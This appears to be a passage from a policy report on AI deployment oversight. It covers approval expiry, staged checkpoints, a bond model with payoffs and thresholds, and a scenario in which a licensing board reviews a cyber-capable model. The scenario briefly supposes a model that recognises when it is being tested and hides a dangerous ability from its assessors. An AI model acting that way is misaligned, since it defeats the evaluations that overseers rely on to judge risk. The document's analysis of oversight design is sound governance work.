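When an approval expires, someone has to review the system again. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. They would combine regular deep reviews with continuous monitoring and extra reviews after major changes or incidents. Suppose the system in the example runs on the developer's computers, and its approval must be renewed every four quarters. If nobody notices the harm until the renewal after quarter 12, immediate deployment is worth 15.4 over 24 quarters. That is much better than the −8 from a permanent deployment but worse than the 20.9 from testing first. Continuous monitoring could close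 that gap by allowing a quicker withdrawal.

An expiry date on an approval achieves nothing once the developer has published the weights. Renewal can also become a formality, because customers will depend on the system by the time the approval expires and an overworked reviewer may renew it without much thought.

Staged release gives the reviewer several chances to find a problem. If each of Hastings-Woodhouse's four types of checkpoint independently caught half of dangerous systems, only about 6% would pass all four. But if every check had the same blind spot, half would still pass. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check had a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a safe system, about 19% of safe systems would be stopped at least once. Each stage should therefore look for a different kind of problem, such as misbehaviour during internal use and then harm that builds up among customers.

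### A bond posted before deployment

Tan proposes that before deploying AGI, a developer put a large sum in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond (an investment that pays out after a specified disaster). The developer would get the money back only if the deployment proved safe.

In his model of a race, the cost of catastrophe *D* does not affect the decision to deploy, because it harms the leader and the follower equally. A bond restores the deterrent because only the leader can lose it. If the bond is *K*, the payoffs are:

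Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)(*D* + *K*) − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's removes *D* but leaves *K*:

(1 − 2*S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*K* − *I*

Leading is better when this is positive, so the developer deploys once the value of the AGI reaches

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*K*) / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

In the earlier example, the winner takes everything, deployment costs 10, the probability of safety is 80%, and a catastrophe costs each side 500.

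| Bond | Value at which the developer deploys | What this matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | The race without a bond |
| 100 | 37.5 | |
| 500 | 137.5 | A developer with no rival |
| 1,000 | 262.5 | A planner who counts the harm to both sides |

To match the planner's decision, the bond has to be twice what one side would lose in a catastrophe, or 2*D*. Tan admits that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe. He thinks bonds would work better for severe disasters that society would survive, and that a smaller bond would still delay deployment somewhat. In the example, if the AGI is worth 100, a bond of 100 would not stop the developer but one above 350 would.

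In his equation, the developer loses the bond only if the system is unsafe, but in his description, it loses the bond for any deployment without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. Under the second rule, the threshold for an uncertified deployment is (*I* + *K*) / ((1 − 2*S*)π), and a bond of 200 is enough to raise it to 262.5. But a developer with a certificate doesn't risk the bond and faces the original threshold of 12.5. The smaller bond works only if the certifier is careful, so it cannot replace good review.

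The bond must also apply to every competitor, since a rival without one would still deploy at 12.5. And it needs a return date. If the developer gets its money back after two years, the bond gives it no reason to worry about harm that begins in the third. A longer period costs the developer more, because locking up $1 billion at 5% interest costs about $50 million a year even if nothing goes wrong.

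### One release through a combined design

Suppose a developer is training a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and wants to sell access to the public. By law, an independent fund assigns two assessors at random during training. They read the training records, interview staff in private, and check a standard list of claims. The process could fail even at this stage if only three organisations are qualified and one of them has assessed the developer's last three models.

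The developer then asks to use the model internally with access to its own code. This requires five votes from a licensing board whose seven members serve staggered 14-year terms. Only four approve, because the assessors report that the model often recognises when it is being tested. The developer limits the model's permissions and adds monitoring, and a month later five approve. But all seven have relied on the same two assessors, so requiring a fifth vote offers little protection if the model has hidden a dangerous ability from both.

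Before the public release, the assessors estimate that open access through a programming interface would add $20 billion a year in expected harm from cyberattacks. The board's limit is $1 billion, so exposure must be no more than 5% of its level under open access. The assessors estimate that selling only to vetted customers would reduce exposure to 4% and add $800 million in expected harm. The board also considers the benefits to companies that would use the model to repair their software, and approves vetted access for 12 months. If criminals pass the identity checks more easily than expected and the true exposure is 8%, the added harm is $1.6 billion, and the board may not find out until the attacks have happened.

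The developer posts a $500 million bond for six years and forfeits the money if it deploys the model more widely than the board allows. The bond deters cheating unless wider access would earn much more than $500 million. In that case the board has to rely mainly on its power to withdraw the licence.

Five months later, the developer connects the model to software that lets it work unsupervised for days. This is a major change, so the approval lapses until the assessors have tested the new system. The rule depends on somebody recognising the change as major. The developer could call it a routine update, and the assessors would notice only if they still had access.

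At the end of the year, the model has a clean record and thousands of customers want the approval renewed. The board asks for evidence that the customers' engineers can still find weaknesses without the model, because incident reports would not show a gradual loss of skill. If nobody tested the engineers before the release, the board has no baseline for comparison. A foreign company has also published the weights of a similar model, so the board must decide whether its restrictions still delay attackers or mainly keep defenders from using the model.
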